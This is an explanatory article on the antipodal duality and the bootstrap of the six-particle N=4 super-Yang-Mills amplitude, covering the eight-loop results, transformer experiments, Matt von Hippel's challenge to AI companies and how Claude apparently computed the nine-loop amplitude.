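−(M_U ⊗ B + M_U ⊗ C + M_V ⊗ C + M_V ⊗ A + M_W ⊗ A + M_W ⊗ B)

Now translate the letters. Each square root contributes a factor of ½, because log √a = ½ log a:

−½(a ⊗ m_v + a ⊗ m_w + b ⊗ m_w + b ⊗ m_u + c ⊗ m_u + c ⊗ m_v)

The two words that end in m_u combine into u ⊗ m_u, because bc = 1/u². The total is

u ⊗ m_u + v ⊗ m_v + w ⊗ m_w

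This is the symbol of the one-loop amplitude that we bootstrapped by hand. It contains no y's, so at one loop the surface gives the whole symbol.

Dixon and colleagues checked the duality through seven loops, where the symbol has about 93 million terms. The duality also holds for constants such as ζ(3), but not for terms with a factor of iπ, because the antipode isn't defined for them. It also explains the form factor's strange rules. In the amplitude, a and b can never be neighbours. Reversing a word doesn't change which letters are neighbours, so the corresponding letters M_U and M_V can't be neighbours in the form factor.

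Nobody has explained the duality physically. The first letter of a word describes branch cuts and the last describes derivatives, so the amplitude's branch cuts correspond to the form factor's derivatives, and vice versa. The 2021 paper calls the relation "doubly bizarre" because any relation between the two quantities is surprising, and the operation that relates them has no known physical meaning. The lecture notes *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) still describe the duality as an observation.

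There is a partial explanation for the original duality. *A Two-Loop Four-Point Form Factor at Function Level* (2024) describes a self-duality of the four-particle form factor. This form factor turns into the three-particle form factor when two of its particles become parallel, and into the six-particle amplitude when three do. The self-duality swaps these two limits, so the original duality follows from it, but nobody knows where the self-duality comes from either. *Antipodal self-duality of square fishnet graphs* (2025) proves a self-duality at every loop order, though only for a family of integrals in a deformed version of the theory. Dixon, Duhr and colleagues (2026) give a second proof for the same family in *Antipodal Self-Duality for Generalized Fishnets from Integrability*, and still describe the physical origin as unknown.

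### From the surface to the whole amplitude

In 2022 physicists knew the form factor to eight loops but the amplitude only to seven. Dixon and Liu assumed that the duality still held at eight loops, which let them use the form factor to get the eight-loop amplitude's symbol on the surface.

Reversing the words was already a sizeable job, because the eight-loop symbol has 1,671,656,292 terms and the group had stored it in a nested format, sorted by the last eight letters. Dixon and Liu partly undid the nesting, until only the last three letters were still separate. They then reversed the pieces, counted the terms again from the other end, and got the same number.

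Next they had to extend the result beyond the surface by recovering all the words containing y's. They grouped the words by their last five letters, so that each ending had a function of weight 11 in front of it. Of the 424 independent endings, 108 contain no y. The duality gives the functions in front of those 108 endings on the surface. At weight 11, such a function's symbol on the surface determines it everywhere, so the y's in the first eleven letters followed without further input.

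Dixon and Liu then used the rules for neighbouring letters to find the other 316 endings. One of these rules requires u ⊗ y_u and y_u ⊗ u to appear with equal coefficients. A word with y_u ⊗ u before its last four letters therefore has the same coefficient as the word with those two letters swapped, which has the y one place closer to the end. Solving for all 316 functions at once would have involved 236,175 unknowns, so they solved for them in layers, the largest of which had 58,128 unknowns.

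This procedure can't detect a function whose words all end in a y, because such a function vanishes everywhere on the surface. There are no such functions through five loops, one at six, three at seven and nine at eight. The one at six loops is the same function that almost every test in the 2019 calculation had missed. Symmetry reduced the nine at eight loops to three. Dixon and Liu then looked at the *origin*, where u, v and w all go to zero and theorists have a formula for the amplitude at every loop order. This fixed two of the three coefficients. The third function's symbol also vanishes at the origin, so its coefficient was left for the next stage.

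That stage turned the symbol into a complete function by finding the terms with zeta values that the symbol drops. These terms had 53,033 possible coefficients in the functions of weight 11. The neighbour rules and symmetry left 65 undetermined, the collinear limit left 17, and the origin left two. Dixon and Liu fixed one of these two by requiring that the complete function have no more independent endings than its symbol. A single term of the near-collinear series fixed the other.

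The last five integrations also needed 16 starting values at the point u = v = w = 1. Dixon and Liu found these by following the amplitude along lines to places where they knew its behaviour, and requiring the results to agree where two lines met.

They then compared the finished amplitude with several limits:

- At the origin, its value agreed with the formula, which they had not needed in full.
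- In the near-collinear limit, it reproduced every further term they calculated.
- In the multi-Regge limit, it also had the expected behaviour.
- Where the momentum hexagon almost crosses itself, the amplitude contains powers of a large logarithm up to the fifteenth. Every coefficient matched an earlier all-loop formula.
- In a *factorization* limit, where the collision splits into two simpler ones, it agreed with the seven-loop NMHV amplitude.

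These tests also support the duality. If the duality had failed at eight loops, the equations would most likely have had no solution, and a wrong symbol on the surface would have been unlikely to give the right behaviour in so many limits.

The numbers look reasonable too. At u = v = w = 1, with the infinities divided out, the amplitude's eight-loop coefficient is about −47.7 million, or −13.9 times the seven-loop one. The ratio of successive coefficients has grown in size at every loop since the fourth and seems to be approaching −16, the value physicists expect if the loop expansion converges whenever g² is less than 1/16.

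### Eighteen times as many terms at each loop

The duality did not remove the problem of size. Somebody still had to bootstrap the form factor first, and its symbol grows quickly:

| Loops | Terms in the form factor's symbol | Growth from the previous loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | |
| 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 636 | 53 |
| 4 | 11,208 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 263,880 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 4,916,466 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 92,954,568 | 18.9 |
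| 8 | 1,671,656,292 | 18.0 |

Cai, Charton and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of 18 in *Recurrent Features of Amplitudes in Planar N=4 Super Yang-Mills Theory*. They counted the words that satisfy the known rules about beginnings, endings and neighbours. The count follows a Fibonacci-like recursion, and its growth per loop approaches a factor of (2 + √5)², or about 17.94. At eight loops, 99.9 percent of the allowed words actually appear, so the number of terms should grow at the same rate, reaching about 30 billion at nine loops.

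At 16 bytes for each word and its coefficient, the eight-loop symbol takes up about 27 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good workstation. The nine-loop symbol would take up about 480 gigabytes, and that is only the part of the amplitude on the surface, without any y's. Sorting by the last eight letters reduces the eight-loop form factor to 5.6 million entries, but that is still 18 times the 312,463 entries in the compressed seven-loop version.

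Solving the equations is the other difficulty. The coefficients of different words depend on each other, so there are far fewer unknowns than terms, and the number of unknowns grows more slowly. In *Transforming the Bootstrap*, Cai, Merz and colleagues (2024) estimated that it grows about fourfold per loop. The number of equations grows at the same rate, so the system has about sixteen times as many entries with each loop, and solving it takes at least sixteen times as much computation. They estimated that the method would become infeasible beyond about nine loops.

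### Predicting the coefficients

*Transforming the Bootstrap* was an attempt to get around this problem with machine learning. The team included Dixon, Kyle Cranmer of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and François Charton of Meta. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, to translate a word in the symbol, such as A ⊗ A ⊗ B ⊗ M_W, into its coefficient. The networks were small by current standards, with 4.5 million to 245 million parameters.

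In the first experiment, the team trained a network on some of the words at a given loop order and tested it on others from the same order. Telling zero coefficients from non-zero ones was easy. At six loops, a network got 99.91 percent right after seeing only 3 percent of the symbol. Predicting the non-zero values was harder, but after training on 62 percent of the five-loop terms, the best network got 99.5 percent of the test cases right. The networks learned the size of each coefficient before its sign, so for a while they got the sign right only by chance and their accuracy stayed around 50 percent.

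The second experiment predicted six-loop coefficients from five-loop ones. A six-loop word has twelve letters. There are 66 ways to remove two of them, and each leaves a ten-letter word from the five-loop symbol. The team gave a network the coefficients of these 66 words, but not the six-loop word itself, and it predicted the six-loop coefficient correctly more than 98 percent of the time. The result showed a closer relation between the two loop orders than anyone had known of.

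The team said it wanted to see whether networks could learn the structure at all, and to look for patterns that people had missed. Neither experiment was a way to calculate nine loops, because the first needs part of the answer as training data and the second learned from known six-loop coefficients. Even 98 percent accuracy would leave around 600 million errors among 30 billion terms. The bootstrap's equations can show that there are errors, but somebody would still have to find and correct them.

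It did find some. Cai and colleagues followed up the strike-out experiment by hand and discovered exact formulas for many coefficients. The simplest is for the word that consists of 2L − 1 copies of A followed by M_W. (They use √A, √B and √C as letters in place of A, B and C, which makes all the coefficients whole numbers.) From one loop to six, its coefficients are

−2, 16, −384, 15,360, −860,160, 61,931,520

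This sequence, apart from its signs, appears in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The number at L loops is 24 − 16L times the one before, and the seven- and eight-loop results fit the same rule. If the rule holds at nine loops, the coefficient is about −68 trillion, which anyone can work out with a calculator.

The team found tens of thousands of such sequences, but only 261 combinations of them are independent. Together with the known rules and one constraint on the form factor's branch cuts, the sequences from lower loops determine all but one of the unknowns at the next loop. Cai and colleagues checked this through seven loops, so they could do without almost all of the near-collinear data. The sequences might also make the equations easier to solve, but the team left that for future work. *Learning Scattering Amplitudes with Transformer Reinforcement Learning* continued the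 machine-learning approach in September 2026.

### A second form factor at eight loops

The conventional bootstrap was improving as well. In December 2025, Dixon presented another eight-loop form factor, calculated with Zhenjie Li. The first form factor's operator is built from two scalar fields, and the new one's is built from three. The new form factor had previously been calculated only to six loops. Dixon and Li used the list of functions from the first form factor, and it worked, although they know of no reason why it should. The new form factor's words end in A, B or C. Reversing them would give words that start with m_u, m_v or m_w, which no amplitude can have. The duality therefore can't explain why the same rules apply, and Dixon called this the main open question.

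Dixon and Li set up the eight-loop equations in a way that matters for nine loops. They cut each sixteen-letter word in the middle, listed 1,495 functions for the first half and 403 for the second, and gave every pairing an unknown coefficient. The resulting table, which they call a *sewing matrix*, has 1,495 × 403 = 602,485 unknowns. They solved for these with Li's own software, modulo a single ten-digit prime. That was enough to recover the exact answer, largely because the 504,153 unknowns in the symbol turned out to be whole numbers.

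In the written version of June 2026, Dixon and Li expect that matching the nine-loop amplitude to the form factor on the parity-preserving surface will be "indispensable". That would require a nine-loop form factor, which nobody had yet published.

At a workshop in May, Pagès (2026, *AI for amplitudes*) described an effort to reach nine loops. The plan was again to build the two halves of the words separately and then find the sewing matrix, which would have about a million unknowns. The project was also training a new kind of transformer on whole equations instead of single words, hiding some entries for it to fill in. The results were preliminary, and Pagès listed solving the equations as the remaining problem.

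## What did Matt von Hippel challenge AI companies to do?

Matt von Hippel wrote on his blog, 4 gravitons, that he got the idea for his challenge from Anastasia Volovich's talk and other discussions at Lancefest, a conference held in June 2026 in honour of Lance Dixon. Volovich, who had helped to shorten the seventeen-page two-loop formula to two lines, called the nine-loop calculation a benchmark "against which any 'AI takeover' should be measured".

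Von Hippel knew how hard these calculations were, because he had helped to set the seven-loop record before he left research.

### The August post

Von Hippel published the challenge on 7 August, in *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026). He starts with a pattern in how experts react to AI. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, Go players could say that their game was too complex for a machine, until AlphaGo showed otherwise. After AlphaFold learned to predict how proteins fold, other scientists could say that it had relied on a lot of labelled data, which their own fields lacked. Now that AI is producing mathematics that impresses people, experts wonder whether it can invent new concepts or handle a subject with less clear rules, like physics.

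He knew that he was about to follow the same pattern. His old field was special, he wrote, and he would "really start to worry" once AI did something meaningful there. The "student-level results" that had come out so far were not enough. He gave four examples of what would be:

- finding out whether a theory called N=8 supergravity diverges at seven loops
- finding the six-particle amplitude in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory at nine loops
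- going one loop beyond the state of the art in gravitational-wave physics
- doing the same in collider physics

Any one of these would count, as long as the AI used only the kind of computing resources an academic has. Von Hippel did not specify a price, a deadline, or how much people could help.

The last two problems are less specific than the others. In gravitational-wave physics, theorists can treat two black holes as particles that exchange gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Including more loops then lets them predict more precisely how the black holes move and what waves they emit. In collider physics, the state of the art depends on the process. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* that the most precise predictions in particle physics use five loops.

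### Does N=8 supergravity diverge?

N=8 supergravity is the gravitational counterpart of N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, with as much supersymmetry as a theory of gravity can have. Physicists don't know whether its loop integrals are finite. The momentum in a loop can be arbitrarily large, and if the integrand does not shrink fast enough as the momentum grows, the integral is infinite. This is called an *ultraviolet divergence*. N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory has no ultraviolet divergences, though its amplitudes have infinities of a different kind.

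In the theories of the Standard Model, physicists can absorb ultraviolet divergences into a few constants that they measure, such as the electron's charge. Gravity is harder because it may keep producing new kinds of divergence. Each one needs a new term in the equations, a *counterterm*, with a new constant to measure. With an endless list of constants, the theory could not predict anything at very high energies. A theory of gravity with no divergences would avoid this problem.

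Some simple counting shows where to look for the first divergence. Each loop brings another factor of Newton's constant, and extra powers of momentum have to balance its units. In D dimensions, an L-loop divergence therefore needs a counterterm with

n = (D − 2)L + 2

powers of momentum. In four dimensions, three loops give n = 8. There is a suitable counterterm, called R⁴, which contains four factors of spacetime curvature worth two powers each. Until about 1998, most physicists therefore suspected that the theory would diverge at three loops, according to the lectures *Ultraviolet Behavior of N=8 Supergravity* (2010). Then the two-loop amplitude turned out to behave better than expected, and the suspicion moved to five loops, then six, then seven.

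Direct calculations supported the delay. The R⁴ divergence was absent at three loops, and *The Ultraviolet Behavior of N=8 Supergravity at Four Loops* (2009) wrote the four-loop amplitude as a sum of 50 integrals and found that it was finite.

At seven loops the formula gives n = 16, which matches a counterterm with eight more powers of momentum than R⁴. *The critical ultraviolet behaviour of N=8 supergravity amplitudes* (2010) argues that the corresponding divergence occurs. Kallosh argued the opposite in *An Update on Perturbative N=8 Supergravity* (2014). A recent analysis had found no possible divergences beyond six loops, and hardly anyone expected one below seven, which suggested that the theory might be finite at every loop order. However, earlier work with the same formalism had predicted a seven-loop divergence, and Kallosh called for an independent check and more direct calculations.

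*Ultraviolet Properties of N = 8 Supergravity at Five Loops* (2018) presented the five-loop calculation. In these formulas the number of dimensions is an ordinary variable, so physicists can raise it gradually until the amplitude diverges. At five loops it diverges at D = 24/5, or 4.8, so it is still finite in four dimensions. But putting D = 24/5 and L = 5 into the formula gives n = 16 again. The counterterm that appears at five loops in 4.8 dimensions is the one that would be needed at seven loops in four dimensions.

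This seems to count against finiteness, but the 2018 paper cautions that a counterterm in one dimension and loop order does not necessarily imply one in another. Symmetry arguments have also missed cancellations before, at four loops in a related theory, N=5 supergravity. A seven-loop calculation would settle the question in four dimensions, but that is two loops beyond the 2018 result.

### Why he wanted a hard computation

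Von Hippel asked for a computation rather than a new idea. In his guest post for Anthropic, he explains that he had heard some well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years and others say that language models were close to their ceiling. He wanted to judge from something he had tried himself. Computation "felt more solid" to him than mathematical breakthroughs, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it.

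In his August post, von Hippel also presented the challenge as a way to test an objection to some of the most frightening AI scenarios. In these scenarios, an AI designs self-replicating nanobots from computer models of molecules, or manipulates people by simulating their minds. Critics reply that there will never be enough computing power. Von Hippel thought physicists could solve any of his four problems by known methods if they had enough computers. If an AI solved one with an academic's resources, it would have found a way around a limit that everyone took seriously, and the critics' reply would look weaker.

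Nine loops was more achievable than von Hippel thought. Claude used methods that Dixon and his collaborators had already developed, and running the code cost much less than running Claude. Song He's group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

The 2024 estimate by Cai and colleagues had already put nine loops near the edge of what the bootstrap could do. They expected each loop to take sixteen times as long as the one before. That growth makes fifteen loops hopeless, but a single extra loop would turn a one-day calculation into one of about two weeks.

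Estimates of the computing power a problem needs are also less certain than they look, because they assume a particular method. The Steinmann relations, for example, had greatly reduced the computation needed for the bootstrap without any faster computers. Similarly, at nine loops, 新智元 reports that the equations on one of Claude's two routes had 1.85 million unknowns and did not fit in memory until Claude used antipodal duality and symmetry to reduce the number to 76,000. This is a modest example of what von Hippel hoped to see, though physicists had discovered the duality five years earlier.

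The result is only weak evidence about nanobots. It would be stronger evidence if physicists could prove that every method needs a huge amount of computation, but they have no such proof for any of von Hippel's four problems. Supergravity at seven loops would still have been a harder test than nine loops in N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory, since it requires two new loops instead of one.

### Which terms were met

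According to 张, two physicists at Anthropic told von Hippel at the end of August that they had completed the challenge. They had met its main terms, since an AI had reached nine loops and the two routes together cost a few thousand dollars, which an academic could afford.

There are two small qualifications. The first is that von Hippel had asked for "the six-particle amplitude", which could be taken to include the NMHV class, whereas Claude computed only MHV. The eight-loop record was also for MHV, though, and he accepted the answer. The second is that, according to 新智元, Fable 5.1, the model that did the work, was publicly released on 1 September, shortly after the physicists had contacted von Hippel. Academics therefore could not have used it for this when Anthropic did, but they could soon afterwards.

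The other three problems were still open when von Hippel discussed the result on 25 September in *It Got to My Field* (2026). He told Anthropic to contact a scientist in the relevant area before trying any of them, partly to make sure the answer could be verified. The nine-loop result happened to be particularly easy to verify. A seven-loop result in supergravity would be harder to verify, because there is no accepted all-loop formula that predicts whether the theory diverges.

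### What $1,000 buys

Von Hippel was mostly unsurprised by what Claude had done. He had expected nine loops to need a new technique that avoided the heavy computation, and it needed only "a clear recipe", which physicists had refined over several papers. The recipe is not easy, but he already thought that good scientific AI systems could carry out this kind of work consistently. He expected people who had followed AI less closely to be more surprised. (Anthropic paid him for the guest post and he has not seen Claude's logs, but he found the company's account plausible.)

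In 4 gravitons, von Hippel compares the result with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. He writes that nine loops was much easier, but cost about $1,000 instead of $15 million. For about $1,000, a theorist can now take a significant next step in an established research programme. Von Hippel had applied for grants with larger annual travel budgets, and thought a new result was a better use of the money than airfare.

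Von Hippel admits that the result taught him little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. That conclusion is reasonable, although it may sound like the habit he described in August, in which an expert finds a new reason for doubt as soon as AI succeeds. He had called nine loops one of the field's big outstanding problems, and after Claude solved it he called it a recipe. But he had also said in advance that the problem mattered to him because it was supposed to show AI getting past a computational limit. That limit turned out to be much lower than he had thought, which made the challenge a poor test of his larger question.

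Von Hippel concludes that if a scientist is stuck on a problem that someone from another field, or a better programmer, could probably solve, then AI can probably solve it too. He makes an exception for quantum gravity, because he thinks the difficulty there is deciding which unwelcome consequences to accept, and more technical skill would not help. The supergravity problem is a technical one, though, because it is about whether one particular theory diverges at seven loops.

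He also warns against treating the result as the limit of what AI can do. He doubts that Anthropic could have done the calculation six months earlier, and thinks anyone who expects progress to stop should have to argue for that view.

### The messages that followed

In response to the guest post, people who believed they had made even greater discoveries with AI wrote to von Hippel. He replied on 16 October with *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026). He explains that physicists are so specialised that only a few people can judge any given idea, and they are easy to find because they write the papers on the subject. Someone who sends the idea to him instead has probably not read those papers, so is less likely to notice if the AI has produced nonsense.

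Von Hippel could not have checked most of these ideas even when he was a physicist, and he no longer follows amplitudes closely enough to check results there. As a journalist, he needs an independent expert to speak well of a result before an editor will publish a story about it, so he advises finding that expert first.

Von Hippel's $1,000 figure was for what a *theoretical physicist* could do with the money. Two physicists chose the nine-loop problem and ran Claude, and Dixon, another physicist, knew how to test the answer. Someone without that background can buy the same computation but may not be able to tell whether it worked.

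Von Hippel also gives a personal reason. He spent years in physics telling himself that not enjoying papers and talks was part of the job, and eventually left. He suggests that people with a talent for using AI choose a subject whose technical literature they like reading.

At Halloween, von Hippel wrote on his blog, 4 gravitons, about mathematicians coming to terms with OpenAI's announcement that it had solved hundreds of open problems. Some had built their lives around being the best at something, and others around having a problem of their own, which a stranger with an AI could now solve on a whim. He thought that most would keep their jobs, since universities still need people to teach mathematics, but would have to find a new purpose, and that their friends in other fields would never quite understand.

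## How did Claude do the calculation?

Claude calculated the nine-loop amplitude in two ways. One calculation bootstrapped the six-particle amplitude directly. The other bootstrapped the three-particle form factor and translated it into the amplitude using antipodal duality, as physicists had done at eight loops.

Claude ran in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for scientists. This system lets an AI work on one problem for a long time, run programs, analyse the results and correct its own mistakes (Antipov, 2026, *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, on the Russian site SecurityLab). Anthropic published the data but not the programs Claude wrote for the calculation. The outline of both routes is public, but many details are not, and some have to be worked out from the physics.

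### The direct route

Claude wrote the program for the direct route in Python, using SymPy, a free library for symbolic mathematics. Symbolic programs work with formulas instead of numbers. For example, SymPy can differentiate log² x and return (2 log x)/x without a value for x.

The program worked in the space of six-particle functions, according to 新智元, so the ansatz was a sum of these functions with unknown coefficients. At nine loops they have weight 18. Claude could start from a complete list of the functions up to weight 11, which Dixon's group had already put online as an 80-megabyte download from SLAC's *Cosmically Normalized Six-Point Amplitudes*. It is unknown whether Claude used this file or rebuilt the list. Either way, it had to get from weight 11 to weight 18, which the published method does one letter at a time.

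From two loops to six, the number of allowed symbols grew by factors of 3.8, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.0 per loop. If the growth keeps slowing at that pace, a rough estimate gives about 60,000 symbols at nine loops and more than 300,000 unknowns in the last step of building them. That step would be about ten times the size of the step from weight 12 to weight 13 in the 2019 calculation.

The ansatz should then shrink quickly. At six loops, symmetry and the rule for last letters reduced the number of unknowns by a factor of about sixteen. The same reduction at nine loops would leave roughly 4,000 unknowns, a small system by modern standards, so most of the work is in building the list.

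The remaining unknowns have to be determined from limits in which physicists already know how the amplitude behaves. The formulas for the collinear, multi-Regge and near-collinear limits and for the origin hold at every loop order, so a nine-loop calculation can use all of them. Neither Antipov nor 新智元 lists the ones Claude used. Claude must have needed more than the collinear and multi-Regge limits, because a function at six loops vanishes in both, and multiplying it by the constant ζ(6) gives a function of weight 18 that also vanishes in both.

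SymPy is a surprising choice for such a large calculation because it is written in Python, which is usually much slower than C++. The 2019 group had needed its own C++ code for weight 14. Antipov reports that the SymPy program ran for about a week on 96 processor cores. That is around 16,000 core-hours, or almost two years on a single core, but a university cluster can easily provide it. A faster program would have saved machine time, but the calculation only had to run once.

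Antipov and 新智元 both describe the direct calculation as using no input from the form factor. If that is right, the older method can reach nine loops without antipodal duality.

### The route through the form factor

For the second route, Claude first needed the nine-loop form factor, which nobody had published. 新智元 reports that Claude turned the whole problem into a very large system of linear equations, again without calculating any Feynman integrals.

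At first, the equations did not fit in memory, because extending the earlier method to nine loops gave about 1.85 million unknowns. That figure comes from a news report, not a paper, but it is plausible. Dixon and Li had 602,485 unknowns for their other form factor at eight loops, and in May Pagès described a project that was expected to have about a million at nine.

Memory runs out because solving the equations fills a large table with non-zero entries. The table has a column for each of the 1.85 million unknowns and at least as many rows, so it has at least 3.4 trillion entries. At eight bytes each, they would take up at least 27 terabytes. Most of the entries are zero at first, and a good program stores only the others. But the standard way to solve the equations is to add multiples of one row to another, and the new row usually has non-zero entries wherever either of the old ones did.

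Claude got around this by using symmetry, and by using antipodal duality to "guess" part of the answer in advance, as 新智元 puts it. That left only about 76,000 unknowns. A full table of that size has 5.8 billion entries and takes up 46 gigabytes, which a well-equipped workstation can hold. Solving it also takes about 14,000 times fewer steps, because there are 24 times fewer unknowns and the number of steps for a full table grows as the cube of that number.

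Using these facts early saves memory. Suppose the unknowns form a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and symmetry makes the entry in row 3, column 8 equal to the one in row 8, column 3, and likewise for every other such pair. Then the computer needs only 500,500 unknowns. Starting with all million and adding almost half a million equations to set the pairs equal would give the same answer, but the computer would have to store a larger system.

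Symmetry explains only part of the reduction. The form factor is the same for all six orderings of the three gluons, so most unknowns belong to groups of six equal ones. This reduces the 1.85 million unknowns to a little over 300,000. The remaining factor of about four presumably came from the duality.

Nobody knew the nine-loop amplitude at this stage either, but the duality could still help. Physicists know many rules that the amplitude has to obey, and the duality turns them into rules for the form factor. It reverses the words, so a rule about how the amplitude's words begin becomes a rule about how the form factor's words end.

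For example, the form factor's words end in M_U, M_V or M_W, and the rules for neighbouring letters allow only three letters before each, so there are nine possible two-letter endings. The letters allowed before M_U are B, C and M_U itself.

In the amplitude, the first two letters have to come from one of the six functions of weight 2 that survived in the one-loop calculation. Three of them are log² a, log² b and log² c, and their words a ⊗ a, b ⊗ b and c ⊗ c become M_U ⊗ M_U, M_V ⊗ M_V and M_W ⊗ M_W. The fourth is Li₂(1 − 1/u), with the symbol

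u ⊗ m_u = −½(b ⊗ m_u + c ⊗ m_u)

So b ⊗ m_u and c ⊗ m_u can appear at the front of the amplitude's words only together, with equal coefficients. Reversing the words and translating the letters gives

−(A ⊗ M_V + A ⊗ M_W)

In the form factor, the endings A ⊗ M_V and A ⊗ M_W must therefore also have equal coefficients, whatever the first sixteen letters are. The last two functions give the corresponding relations for B and C. These relations reduce the nine endings to six independent ones before anyone calculates the amplitude. Longer endings obey more relations of this kind.

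新智元 does not specify which relations Claude used. Physicists already knew that the form factor's last few letters obey such rules, as Dixon mentioned in his December 2025 talk, so the 1.85 million figure may include some of the savings. Claude could also have taken coefficients from its own direct calculation, but then the two routes would not be independent, and 张 reports that they were.

Claude then applied the rules of the bootstrap in stages, eliminating the 76,000 unknowns until only one solution remained. Reversing the words of that solution gave the symbol of the nine-loop amplitude on the parity-preserving surface.

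This is still only part of the amplitude. At eight loops, Dixon and Liu had to extend the symbol beyond the surface and then find the terms that the symbol drops. It is unclear how far Claude took the second route beyond the surface. Antipov reports that the complete function was calculated only once. It more likely came from the direct route, which works with complete functions of all three cross ratios from the start.

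### Solving equations with remainders

The equations are linear, but there are tens of thousands of them, and rounding errors can build up when a computer solves that many with ordinary arithmetic. Storing 1/3 as 0.3333333333333333 introduces a tiny error, and after billions of steps a number that should be zero may come out as 0.0000001. This could ruin the result of a bootstrap, because an equation that merely repeats what the others imply should reduce to 0 = 0 but may instead reduce to 0 = 0.0000001. Strictly speaking, that would mean the equations contradict each other and the amplitude is not in the ansatz.

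Exact fractions have no rounding errors, but they get longer. Adding 1/3 and 1/7 gives 10/21, and adding 1/11 to that gives 131/231. After thousands of steps, a single fraction can have thousands of digits, even if the final answer is as simple as 2/3.

According to 新智元, Claude solved the form-factor equations entirely in whole numbers, using large primes. The usual way to do this is to replace each number with its remainder after division by a prime. Modulo the prime 101, for example, 204 becomes 2, because 204 = 2 × 101 + 2. No number is larger than 100, and nothing gets rounded.

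Fractions turn into whole numbers too. Take the equation

3x = 2

The ordinary solution is 2/3. Modulo 101, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 34, because 3 × 34 = 102, which has remainder 1. So x = 2 × 34 = 68. As a check, 3 × 68 = 204, which has remainder 2.

To get the fraction back, multiply 68 by small numbers until the remainder is small as well:

1 × 68 = 68

2 × 68 = 136, remainder 35

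3 × 68 = 204, remainder 2

The third line says that 3x = 2, so x = 2/3. (For large primes, Euclid's ancient method for finding common divisors does this search in a few dozen steps.)

The modulus has to be a prime so that division by any nonzero number works. Modulo 100, the equation 2x = 1 has no solution, because the remainder of 2x is always even. A prime can still fail if it divides one of the numbers in the equations. Modulo 101, for example, the solvable equation 101x = 5 becomes 0 = 5. This is very unlikely with a prime of ten digits or more.

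A small prime can also give the wrong fraction. Suppose the true answer is 20/3. Modulo 101 this becomes 74, but so does −7/4, and a search for the fraction with the smallest numbers would return −7/4. A second prime reveals the mistake, because modulo 103 the two fractions become 41 and 24. The true answer's remainders, 74 and 41, are together enough to recover 20/3.

In general, a prime p is enough when the numerator and denominator are both smaller than about √(p/2). For 101 the limit is 7, and for a ten-digit prime it is between about 22,000 and 70,000. Dixon and Li needed only one ten-digit prime at eight loops. 新智元 reports that Claude's method allowed it to repeat the calculation with several large primes as a check, but does not give their size. If a recovered answer is wrong, the chance that it matches the result from another ten-digit prime is less than one in a billion.

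Li's program for solving such equations was already public, and Dixon had given its address in his talk. Anthropic has also not disclosed whether Claude used it for the form factor or wrote its own solver.

### What the answer looks like

The symbol on the surface has more than 30 billion terms, as expected from Cai and colleagues' growth factor of about 18 per loop. The 76,000 unknowns determine all of these terms, an average of about 400,000 terms per unknown. The count excludes words with y's.

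At low loop orders, physicists can write out all the words. In *Using Transformers to Compute Scattering Amplitudes*, Wilhelm (2024) writes the one-loop form factor on one line of a slide, as six two-letter words with the coefficient −2 in front. The dataset *Symbol Representation of the Three Gluon Form Factor* (2024) stores the symbols for loops one to five in a single file. A complete list would be impractical at nine loops, and it would still leave out the constants that the symbol drops.

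Claude handed in its answer in a format that Dixon's group had already established, 新智元 reports, and Dixon guessed that it was being courteous. The format on the SLAC page describes each amplitude through its derivatives, plus its value at the point u = v = w = 1. Here is how that works for the one-loop function from the hand calculation,

F = Li₂(1 − 1/u) + Li₂(1 − 1/v) + Li₂(1 − 1/w)

Its derivative is

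dF = log u d log m_u + log v d log m_v + log w d log m_w

and at u = v = w = 1 it is zero, because Li₂(0) = 0. These two facts determine F everywhere. To find its value at u = v = w = 1/4, for example, start from zero at the first point and integrate dF along a line to the second. The result is 3 Li₂(−3), or about −5.82.

At nine loops there are many more layers of derivatives, from weight 17 down to logarithms. Each function also needs a value at u = v = w = 1, which supplies the constants that the symbol leaves out. Many of the 30 billion words share beginnings, and the nested format stores each beginning only once.

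Antipov says the data also include reference values and a description of the checks. Someone who writes a new program to evaluate the amplitude can compare its output with the reference values before trusting it elsewhere.

The accounts differ on where the files are. 张 reports that they are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. Antipov links to a separate web page for Claude's data and mentions Zenodo only for the symbols from Song He's group. Both could be right, since researchers often store large files on Zenodo and describe them elsewhere.

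The web page's address contains the word "cosmic", as does the title of the SLAC page, where it refers to a particular way of dividing out the infinities. The amplitude is also divided by a constant that depends on the coupling, chosen so that the result obeys the restrictions from the cosmic Galois group. Claude's result probably follows the same convention. Comparing it with an amplitude in another convention, such as BDS-like, would require converting one of them first, or the lower-weight terms with zeta values would disagree.

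### What came from the papers and what came from Claude

Most of the physics came from the papers. Dixon and his collaborators had developed the alphabet, the rules for neighbouring letters and the restrictions on constants, and had discovered the duality. Other physicists had supplied formulas for several of the limits. According to 新智元, Dixon wrote that Claude may understand his papers from 2019 and 2023 better than anyone except himself and his co-authors. Those two papers describe the direct bootstrap and the form-factor method, the two routes Claude used.

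Claude wrote the code, which was a substantial part of the work. Papers on the bootstrap explain which conditions to impose but leave out most of what a program needs, such as how to store the functions and in which order to solve the equations. 新智元 compares the calculation to a house of cards, because one wrong sign can ruin the whole result.

This fragility has one advantage for an unsupervised programmer. A wrong sign in one of the conditions will usually leave the equations with no solution, so the program fails visibly instead of returning a wrong amplitude. The programmer can also test the same code at lower loop orders, where the answers are already known. Antipov reports that Claude's procedure reproduced the eight-loop result.

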